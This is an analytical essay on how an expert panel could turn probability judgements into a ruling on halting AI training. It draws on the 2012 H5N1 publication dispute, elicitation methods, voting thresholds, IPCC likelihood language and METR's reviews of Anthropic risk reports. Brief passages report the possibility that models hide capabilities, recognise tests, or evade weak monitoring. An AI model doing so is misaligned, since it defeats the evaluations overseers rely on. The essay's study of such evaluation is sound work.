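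In late 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research that others could misuse, faced a decision much like a halt ruling. Two teams had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but more than half of the people with confirmed infections had died. Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, had sent his to *Nature*. The board had to advise whether the journals should publish them.

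In December the board unanimously advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors as "non-binding recommendations", according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board worried mainly about bioterrorism, but also feared that more laboratories would take up the work and one would let the virus escape.

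The December plan required a secure way to give the missing details to health officials and researchers who needed them, but those who discussed it concluded that nobody could build one quickly, if at all. In February, participants at a WHO meeting heard unpublished data and supported publishing both papers in full. The authors then revised their manuscripts. Fouchier's new version made clear that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012).

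The board met again in private on 29 and 30 March 2012. It questioned both authors and heard from flu researchers, journal editors and security officials. All 18 voting members favoured publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The 18 specialists had read the same manuscript and questioned its author, but they disagreed about what it described. The majority held that the manuscript would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority held that it was "immediately and directly enabling", because the altered virus did spread between ferrets and appeared to be as dangerous as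 its parent strain. The majority also expected the mutations to help people who monitor flu in birds and other animals, while the minority thought that watching for laboratory mutations might distract them from the ones that matter in nature.

The board's advice was not binding, so somebody else had to decide. In April, Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, announced that he and the health secretary accepted it. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) gives their reasons. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

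One of the six dissenters, the University of Minnesota epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, thought the process had been unfair. He wrote to the NIH that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". The letter leaked within weeks, and CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes it at length. Osterholm runs the centre that publishes *CIDRAP News*. He complained that the experts who told the board how hard it would be to copy the experiments did the same kind of research, so the board's advice would affect their own work. He also called the classified security briefing nearly useless.

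Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, rejected these criticisms point by point, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that the board had judged revised papers, not simply reconsidered its December advice. She said her staff had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comment from Osterholm. She added that he had presented some of the supposedly missing arguments himself.

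Patterson's reply is fairly convincing on the details. But the NIH had paid for both studies and organised the meeting that judged them, which would invite suspicion however well it chose the speakers. The quarrel also shows how panel members' errors become correlated. All 18 members heard the same speakers and briefing, so a one-sided agenda would have pushed many votes the same way, and the 12 votes for publication were weaker evidence than 12 separate judgements would have been.

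Twelve of 18 is exactly two-thirds, a common threshold, so one more dissenter would have left a simple majority for publication but not a two-thirds majority. If the board had needed unanimity, it could have given advice in December but none on Fouchier's paper in March.

The 12-to-6 vote also doesn't show why so many members changed their position in three months. Some may have decided that the virus was less dangerous than they had thought. Others may have seen more benefit in publishing, or concluded that secrecy would fail. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who had opposed funding the research, told *Nature* that the change was practical, since much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. If each member had also recorded, in both December and March, how likely the paper was to help someone make a dangerous virus, readers could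 have seen whether members had changed their view of the danger or only of what to do about it.

### Asking for probabilities

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical judgements. A halt panel might ask each member for the probability that a model, given a stated budget and four weeks, would train a better successor without human intervention. The question has to be precise enough that members who disagree are disagreeing about the model, not about what the question means.

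The oldest well-known method is Delphi. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, without meeting. A facilitator shows them the group's answers, and they answer again, sometimes over several rounds. This keeps a famous or forceful member from dominating. But *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, notes that experts' answers may converge over the rounds without becoming more accurate. Improvement seems to depend on whether the experts also see the reasons behind each other's answers. Experts who never talk also have trouble discovering that they have understood a question differently.

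The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation to Delphi. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best estimate. Asking for the extremes first discourages experts from fixing on one number too early. The experts then see all the answers and debate them, online or in person, with a facilitator to keep the discussion going. Finally, each expert privately gives a new estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, and the spread of their final answers stays on record.

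Hanea and her co-authors tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament that a research agency of the American intelligence services began in 2011. About 150 people, ranging from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, worked in groups of around ten on questions such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. They report that the dependence between answers was effectively the same before and after the groups talked, so discussion did not seem to make the members' errors more alike. That is encouraging for a panel that wants its members to argue before they vote, though these forecasters had no employers or governments with a stake in the answers.

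### Should better judges count for more?

IDEA does not specify how to combine the final answers. A plain average gives every member equal weight. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

The test questions come from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers when they reply, but the organisers know them or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The organisers then compute two scores.

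The first score, statistical accuracy, is roughly the chance that someone whose ranges were 90% reliable would do as badly as the expert did, or worse, by bad luck. On ten questions, such a person would miss about once on average. They would miss three or more about 7% of the time, and seven or more about once in 110,000 times. The second score, information, is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, an expert could score well by giving ranges so wide that they would hardly ever miss. An expert's weight is the two scores multiplied together, or zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff. Accuracy scores differ between experts by factors of thousands and information scores usually by much less, so an expert whose narrow ranges often miss can't get much weight.

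The panel's answer is then the weighted average of the members' whole probability distributions, not just of their best guesses. This can make a large difference. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, but the combined distributions, weighted or not, had midpoints close to 200.

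Good evidence shows that experts differ in this kind of skill. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies completed between 2006 and early 2015 were statistically accurate. To check whether high scores were due to luck, Cooke and his co-authors randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel. The shuffled panels did not reproduce the real panels' gaps between strong and weak members, and chance would produce such a result at most about once in a million times.

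Testing whether the weights improve a panel's answers is harder, because people consult experts about quantities they cannot measure and whose true values rarely become known later. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set weights using 80% of the test questions and tried them on the rest. Weighting beat a plain average in 26 of the 33 studies. In the 2020 update, with 49 studies and 530 experts, it did better in 42. Most of the gain came from narrower ranges, and on the held-out questions the weighted panels were slightly less statistically accurate than the plain averages, scoring 0.43 against 0.54.

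Cooke helped to write both of these evaluations of his own method, and others have been less impressed. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, left out one question at a time and found that weighting beat a plain average in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Later researchers who used the same approach found a clear advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is biased against weighting. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. If one tail is removed from the record, the first expert's weight rises to four times the second's, so their combined forecast gives tails only a 32% chance just when they have to predict a tail. The argument is sound, but it doesn't explain every poor result, because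 in one of the 33 studies weighting did worse than a plain average however Colson and Cooke divided the questions.

Diplomats would probably have a different objection, that weighting often gives all the influence to one person. In 12 of the 33 studies, the best-performing version of the method reproduced the best expert's answers, and Cooke and colleagues found that weighting helped most when this happened. Governments that had spent months balancing the nationalities on a nine-member panel would not be pleased if a test left eight of the members with no influence.

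The hardest part for a halt panel would be finding the test questions. The studies since 2006 typically used about ten each, in fields such as food safety and volcanology, where years of measurements were available. An AI panel could ask its members to predict how a forthcoming model will score on a new set of tasks, or how long an agent will work before somebody has to step in. The answers would arrive within weeks. But those questions would test skill at predicting familiar measurements, while the ruling would concern an ability that no earlier system had, so a member's record on last year's models may be a poor guide to how well they judge this year's. Staff of the leading developers would also have an unfair advantage on the test, since some would have seen internal results. Weighting members by their scores could therefore give the most influence to those with the most at stake.

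A cautious panel could score its members' accuracy for several years and publish the scores without using them as weights. The scores would still show whether the panel as a whole tends to be overconfident. For the ruling itself, members could discuss the case openly and then give their probabilities in secret. A simple average of those probabilities is easier to defend than a weighted one to a government that the panel has just ruled against.

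### Deadlock, abstention and the burden of proof

Unlike averaging, voting can fail to produce a verdict. Suppose the treaty required two-thirds of the panel, or six of its nine members, to agree on either a halt or a clearance. With independent members who are each right 60% of the time, the panel would reach neither in 42% of cases. Under a simple majority rule, nine members can't tie, but if one falls ill, the remaining eight would split evenly 23% of the time. The UN AI Panel, which has 40 members, could also tie, but would do so only about 6% of the time.

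The usual ways to resolve a disagreement are to give the chair a casting vote or to meet again after more tests. Both need a time limit, because under the example clause members who oppose a halt could otherwise prevent one by prolonging the discussion.

Abstentions can shift the result without anyone noticing. A member might abstain because of ties to the developer or because the evidence is too poor to judge. If two of nine members abstain and the rule is a majority of those voting, the panel catches 71% of real crossings, almost as many as before. If the rule is a majority of all nine members, five of the remaining seven must vote yes, and the catch rate falls to 42%. An abstention then has the same effect as a vote against a halt, even if the member meant to stay neutral. Alternates would solve the problem for conflicts of interest. A member who is unsure could give a probability near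 50% instead of abstaining, which would give the parties at least some information.

The NSABB's findings put the burden of proof on those who wanted to withhold the paper. The board supported unrestricted publication unless the information could pose "a significant and near-term risk" through direct misuse, or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. A treaty could do the reverse and halt training unless two-thirds of the panel voted to clear the model. In the independent nine-member example, this rule would catch 90% of real crossings, compared with 48% when two-thirds must vote for a halt, but false halts would rise from 10% to 52%.

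The voting rule matters most when the evidence is poor. If every member of a nine-person panel is in effect guessing at random, a panel that needs six votes to halt will do so about 25% of the time, and one that needs six votes to clear will halt about 75% of the time, whatever the model can do. A treaty could reduce this effect by setting two thresholds, so that four votes extend a waiting period for further tests and six order a halt. If members are right 60% of the time, this rule would delay or halt about 90% of the models that have the capability and about half of those that lack it.

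## How does a statement of confidence become a yes or a no?

A panel that collects probabilities instead of votes still has to turn them into a ruling. Suppose the members, after discussion, put the chance that a new model "can carry out AI research without human help" at 15%. In an assessment, they could simply call this unlikely. For a ruling, somebody has to decide whether 15% is enough to halt training, and that depends on how much harm would come from halting unnecessarily and from failing to halt when necessary.

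### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC has the best-known system for wording uncertain findings, called calibrated language, in which fixed verbal terms stand for stated ranges of probability or levels of confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) lists seven terms for likelihood. "Virtually certain" means a probability of 99 to 100%, "very likely" 90 to 100%, "likely" 66 to 100%, "about as likely as not" 33 to 66%, "unlikely" 0 to 33%, "very unlikely" 0 to 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" 0 to 1%. The ranges overlap, so a very unlikely outcome is also unlikely, and IPCC authors may treat the boundaries as approximate.

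Confidence has its own scale, with five levels from very low to very high. The level depends on how good the evidence is and how much agreement there is, and it is not a probability. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can have very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not, while someone who has never seen the coin might also say 50% with hardly any evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express that kind of ignorance.

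They also tell authors to state an event's likelihood only when they have high or very high confidence in it. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report that without assigning a confidence level. This is honest and does little harm in a climate report. But a newly trained model will often fall into this category, so a panel that followed the guidance would give no number in many of the cases that most need a ruling.

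### How readers understand the words

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the likelihood terms as the IPCC intends. At the University of Illinois, 223 volunteers read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each one, they estimated the probability its authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values that could have been meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also look up the IPCC's table of terms at any time. The rest saw a numerical range printed beside each term, either the official range or a narrower one.

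| Term | IPCC range | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90 to 100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% | 33% | 17% |

Volunteers read the strong terms as weaker than the IPCC intended. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Without numbers, the median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and access to the table helped only slightly. Awkward double negatives in some of the adapted sentences may have confused people about the terms at the low end of the scale, although Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

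Budescu (2016) reports in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that a later study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages and found the same drift towards 50% in every sample. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of people interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, and 40% did when they also saw numbers. Numbers also made interpretations more alike across languages, which would be useful for a treaty with English and Chinese texts. Budescu recommends printing a range beside every term and choosing ranges that do not overlap. That is good advice, but most people still misread the terms even when they see the numbers.

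### Where to draw the line

The decision threshold is the probability above which ruling yes does less expected harm than ruling no. To find it, let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability. Let *F* be how much more harm a false halt does than correctly letting training continue, and *M* how much more harm a missed crossing does than correctly stopping training.

If the panel rules yes, it makes a mistake only if the model lacks the capability, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it rules no, it makes a mistake only if the model has the capability, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*. A yes is better when

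(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a missed crossing to the harm from a false halt. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a missed crossing is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and if it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%. With a ratio of nine and a 15% chance that the model has the capability, the expected harm is 0.85 units for a yes and 1.35 for a no, so the panel should order a halt.

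This result is awkward to defend in public. If the panel's probabilities are accurate, 85% of the halts it orders at 15% will be false. Each one could still be the right decision when the panel made it, just as it can be right to evacuate a building for a bomb threat that is probably a hoax. The parties should count the trust the panel loses with each false halt as part of *F*, which would raise the threshold somewhat.

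The IPCC's vocabulary cannot settle such a case. If the threshold is 10%, a finding that the capability is "unlikely" could mean 3%, which is a no, or 30%, which is a yes. The range for "very unlikely" ends at 10%, but that limit is approximate. Other organisations use different ranges. The EU's food safety agency uses ranges that do not overlap, so "likely" covers only 66 to 90%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. American intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for 5 to 20%, according to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), so their term also covers both sides of a 10% threshold.

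Verbal terms would be even riskier if someone outside the panel made the ruling, as the WHO's Director-General does. An official who applied a 10% threshold but read "very unlikely" as 33%, as the median volunteer did, would halt training over a finding meant to clear the model.

"Unlikely" also gives the wrong impression when it accompanies a halt. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one of them, readers took two phrases to mean similar probabilities, about 24% for "it is unlikely" and about 19% for "there is a small possibility". Yet when asked to complete the sentence, 97% of those who read "unlikely" picked a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". Readers of "unlikely" were also about twice as likely to think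 the scientist was disagreeing with other scientists.

The participants were British members of the public reading about floods and warming. Government lawyers would presumably read more carefully, but a minister would still have to explain the halt to the public. "The panel found it unlikely that the model has this ability, so training must stop" sounds like a mistake. If the minister said instead that "the panel found a 15% chance", people would at least have reason to ask what the threshold is. In another of the experiments, a range of 10 to 33% drew readers' attention to the possibility that the event would happen, much as "a small probability" did.

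### Can scientists leave the costs to others?

Scientists may feel that it is not their job to weigh the harm of a false halt against the harm of a missed crossing. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gave the classic version of what philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk, and they have debated the issue since. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science, whether or not they notice.

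He also wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. A panel deciding whether to let a training run continue would face a similar question.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and only report how probable they are. In his example, tests make it highly probable that a batch of vaccine contains no active polio virus. That probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis is the same in both cases and doesn't specify how the vaccine will be used, so there is no single answer to whether a scientist should accept it.

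Under a halt clause, everyone knows what a yes will trigger, so the worry about unknown uses of the panel's finding mostly disappears. But Jeffrey's division of labour still suits a treaty rather well. The panel would report a probability, and the parties would already have agreed how to act on it.

Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 15% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 15%. Taken literally, this argument is weak, because a person can be 15% confident of something without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. It is more persuasive when applied to a panel's published figure, because the members have to agree that they have done enough testing to publish it.

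The philosopher Heather Douglas made a better case in 2000, arguing that scientists risk harmful errors long before they accept or reject anything, when they choose methods, classify observations and interpret results. One of her examples was a study of rats fed dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Over the following years, different groups of pathologists examined the same liver slides and disagreed about how many tumours they contained. A pathologist has to decide whether to count doubtful cases as tumours, which risks overstating the danger, or leave them out, which risks understating it. Any probability calculated from the slides depends on that choice.

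AI evaluators make similar choices. In the invented example of fifty research projects, the model completed forty, but in six of those a person had to restart a crashed machine. The success rate is 80% if those six count as successes and 68% if they do not. Panel members who start from different rates will probably end up with different probabilities, even if none has thought about the downsides of a halt.

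Douglas accepts that values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not that they can be reasons to believe a claim. On this view, a panel member who fears an AI catastrophe may ask for more evidence before clearing a model, but should not report a probability of 15% while believing it is 5%.

Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey. He also defends the philosopher Isaac Levi's objection that deciding how to act requires value judgements but deciding what to believe does not. A halt is an action, so even on Levi's view somebody must make a value judgement. The parties could make the largest such judgement by fixing the threshold. For the smaller ones that Douglas describes, the panel could publish its probability under each reasonable way of counting, so that governments could see whether a choice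 about how to count crashed machines had decided the ruling.

### Fixing the costs in advance

The parties would need only the ratio of *M* to *F*, so they would not have to put a price on a catastrophe. They could also negotiate the threshold directly, without estimating the ratio. Two governments could sign a clause that requires a halt at 10% even if one thinks both mistakes would be ruinous and the other thinks both would be modest.

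They would need to set *M* at the harm of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance of one that a missed crossing adds, because a model could have the named capability without causing a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would do 900 times as much harm as a false halt, and missing a crossing adds a 1% chance of it, then *M* is nine times *F*. A government that put the added chance at 10% would get a ratio of 90 and a threshold of about 1%. Most of the disagreement about AI risk would therefore return in the negotiations over the threshold, but the panel would not have to resolve it.

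Regulators in other fields set such numbers in advance. Aviation authorities set acceptable probabilities of catastrophic failure per flight hour, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, notes that frontier AI lacks aviation's long records and well-understood kinds of failure. It expects that setting limits on AI risk will require difficult discussions about values among many parties, and it describes as an open question how to determine that a threshold has been crossed.

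The harms also depend on the terms of the halt. Suppose a missed crossing does nine times as much harm as a false halt that lasts a year. If the treaty limited the first halt to three months, with renewal only after a new ruling, a false halt might do a quarter as much harm. *M* would stay about the same, provided the panel renewed justified halts. The ratio would then rise to 36 and the threshold would fall to about 3%. A short, renewable halt would therefore justify ruling yes on weaker evidence, and parties who changed the length of the halt should revisit the threshold.

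A published threshold tempts members to adjust their estimates to get the ruling they want. If the threshold is 10%, for example, a member who wants a halt can report 11% and one who opposes it can report 9%, and nobody could prove that either was insincere. The parties can't keep the threshold secret if it is written into a treaty. Published accuracy scores would expose members who persistently exaggerate, but not a member who did so once. If members also wrote down their estimates before the discussion, as in the IDEA protocol, the panel could see whose final estimate had moved just across the threshold.

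Which governments should have a say in the costs, and whether scientists should have any, is a question of legitimacy that arithmetic cannot answer.

### When the experts give a range

Scientists often prefer to give a range. If a panel reports a probability of 5 to 20% and the threshold is 10%, the answer is yes at the top of the range and no at the bottom.

If the members can say how much weight they put on each value in the range, the panel needs only the weighted average to rule, because the expected loss from either ruling changes in a straight line as *p* changes. An average of 12% calls for a halt whether the range is 11 to 13% or 1 to 40%. The width of the range matters when deciding whether to run more tests, because if the range is wide, a good test could still change the ruling.

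Combining several members' probabilities raises a similar problem. Suppose eight of nine members put the probability at 2% and the ninth puts it at 90%. The average is almost 12%, so with a 10% threshold one member would halt training against the judgement of the other eight. The median, or middle estimate, is 2%, so training would continue. But the median would still be 2% if four of the nine members said 90%, so using it can mean disregarding serious concern from almost half the panel. A simple average is easy to defend when the threshold is near 50%, but with a low threshold it gives a single dissenter a lot of power. The treaty would have to specify how to combine the estimates, and perhaps require a second meeting if the average and the median lead to different rulings.

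The members may sometimes think that no probability is justified. Jeffrey describes an alternative from the statistician Abraham Wald, called minimax, which doesn't use probabilities for the hypotheses. The decision-maker finds the worst expected loss under each policy and picks the policy for which that loss is smallest. Suppose a false halt is a loss of 1 unit and a missed crossing is a loss of 9. The worst expected loss is then 1 unit for always halting, 9 for never halting, and 1.8 (0.2 × 9) for halting whenever a model passes a capability test that misses 20% of the models with the capability.

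In this example, the minimax policy would be to halt every model regardless of the test result. Following the test would be the minimax choice among these three policies only if the test missed fewer than one capable model in nine. Jeffrey calls minimax a counsel of "extreme conservatism or pessimism", and it would be hard to win support for it as a rule for ordinary cases. For a range that straddles the threshold, a limited extension for another test seems more sensible.

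### "Shown" or "cannot be ruled out"

Treaty drafters may prefer a verbal standard of proof to a number. They could require a halt when evaluators have "shown" that the model has the capability, or when they "cannot rule out" that it does. If "shown" means a probability of at least 95%, then by the formula the standard makes sense only if a false halt is 19 times as bad as a missed crossing, which few people who want a capability trigger believe. If "cannot rule out" means a probability of at least 5%, the standard makes sense only if a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false halt.

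However, "cannot be ruled out" sets no minimum probability. Read strictly, it covers a one-in-a-million chance, as well as any model that nobody has tested. The IPCC distinguishes good evidence that a probability is small from too little evidence to judge, but this wording covers both. A drafter who chose it would still need to set a probability below which a possibility can be dismissed.

The standard also affects how developers behave. If evaluators must show that a model is capable, a developer can avoid a halt by running few tests and sharing little. If evaluators must instead rule the capability out, missing evidence counts against the developer, who then has a reason to test thoroughly and give outsiders access. This advantage is small if the available tests can't reliably detect the capability.

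Anthropic has already used a version of the second standard. In May 2025 it released its Claude Opus 4 model with a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). One threshold in its safety policy is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, the stricter protections apply if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it.

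Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. Its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the threshold not to need them. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had examined. The company had not determined that the model needed the protections, but it could not rule this out, so it applied them as a precaution. It kept testing and said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold.

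If the policy had required proof that the model was dangerous, an unfinished evaluation would have left the weaker protections in place. Anthropic also observed that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model gets closer to a threshold. A panel should expect the same, so it would take longest to rule on the cases where the answer mattered most.

Anthropic also had to find that the model did not need the still stricter ASL-4 protections, and this time it said it had ruled the need out. A critical article, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, objected that the company's policy did not publicly define ASL-4, which made the claim harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders would have the same difficulty with a panel that ruled out a capability without a published definition.

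OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it released its ChatGPT agent with extra biological safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

These decisions are weaker precedents for a halt than they appear, because the companies still released the models. A false alarm meant some extra computing power and security work for Anthropic, and an occasional refusal of a legitimate question for its users. With such a small *F*, a very low threshold made sense. Suppose that missing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards, so that the threshold for safeguards is 1%. If a false halt is eleven times as bad as unneeded safeguards, then missing a dangerous model is only nine times as bad as a false halt, and the threshold for a halt is 10%. A 4% chance that the model has the capability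 would then justify the safeguards but not the halt.

A treaty could use both standards. If evaluators could not rule out the capability, the developer would have to add safeguards, open the model to further tests and wait before using it to build a successor. The panel would order a halt only if it then put the probability of the capability above the higher threshold.

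## Can experts measure and judge AI capabilities well enough?

A panel can meaningfully compare its estimate with a 10% threshold only if the estimate is reliable. Its members may be unable to examine the model, may rely on tests that measure something other than the ability named in the clause, or may misread good evidence.

### Getting to see the model

The AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel work from published research, but the first model to meet a halt trigger may be one that nobody outside its developer has used. This is especially likely under the example clause, because a developer whose model "can carry out AI research without human help" has good reason to use it internally before selling it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an unreleased internal model, Model 2, which the company considered slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic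 Risk Report* that Model 2 also scored higher on a test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers.

METR published an outside review of that report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

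The last doubt is the most serious, because if Anthropic's methods would have produced the same reassuring result in a more dangerous year, the result is weak evidence about this one. Anthropic partly concedes the point. It lists as limitations that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

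The reviewers had read the internal version of the risk report, with examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A panel confined to published work would have missed this, and would have come away too reassured. Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's document, and the company could have vetoed their review. (It did not redact anything, and they say they changed none of their conclusions.)

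METR's access has since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get company hardware, desks and nearly the same use of internal systems as its own risk team, with no company veto over their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). But Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. It heavily redacted the November assessment of how far AI was speeding up its research, saying it wanted to remove details that could help other developers go faster. METR says some of the missing material is hard even to describe without revealing it.

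METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second document from November, is the closest thing yet to an outside ruling on a trigger like the example clause. The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. They did not reach a firmer conclusion, even though they had unusually good access and the models were months old. Anthropic had also changed the threshold since its previous risk report, which it could not have done if the threshold were set by a treaty.

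Judging whether a halt trigger has been met is difficult partly because a company's internal evidence rarely matches the wording of the clause. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the November assessment suggested AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but researchers could work twice as fast and still be doing the research themselves. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a figure from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. This is closer to what a panel would want to know, though not everyone agrees on what leading a task involves.

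### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI capability on a scale that non-specialists can understand. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed on the short tasks and fail on the long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and calculates the time horizon from it.

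In its simplest form the curve is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025.

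If *b* were 1, for example, a model with a time horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about seven hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. The 27-hour figure therefore does not mean that the model can be left alone for that long. A clause that used time horizons would have to name a success rate as well as a length, and the choice of rate could matter more than a year of AI progress.

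The human times behind METR's time horizon curve are less certain than the curve suggests. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which supports the trend, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for people who tried and failed raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

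Forecasters can tolerate these errors because they mainly need the growth rate, but a halt trigger depends on the level. Suppose a clause set the line at 40 hours, roughly a working week, and the best model measured 27. If the same errors applied to the new tasks, counting failed human attempts could alone raise that model's measurement to almost 40 hours. The systematic error, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, would put its true horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. At the current pace, models improve by that factor in a little over four months. The panel could be fairly confident that a model would cross the line within the year without knowing whether one already had.

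### Harder to measure

Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that the capabilities that matter for AI research "are getting harder to measure". Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so those people's performance is no longer an upper limit. Longer tasks are also expensive, because timing one person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days, and several people have to finish it before the average means much.

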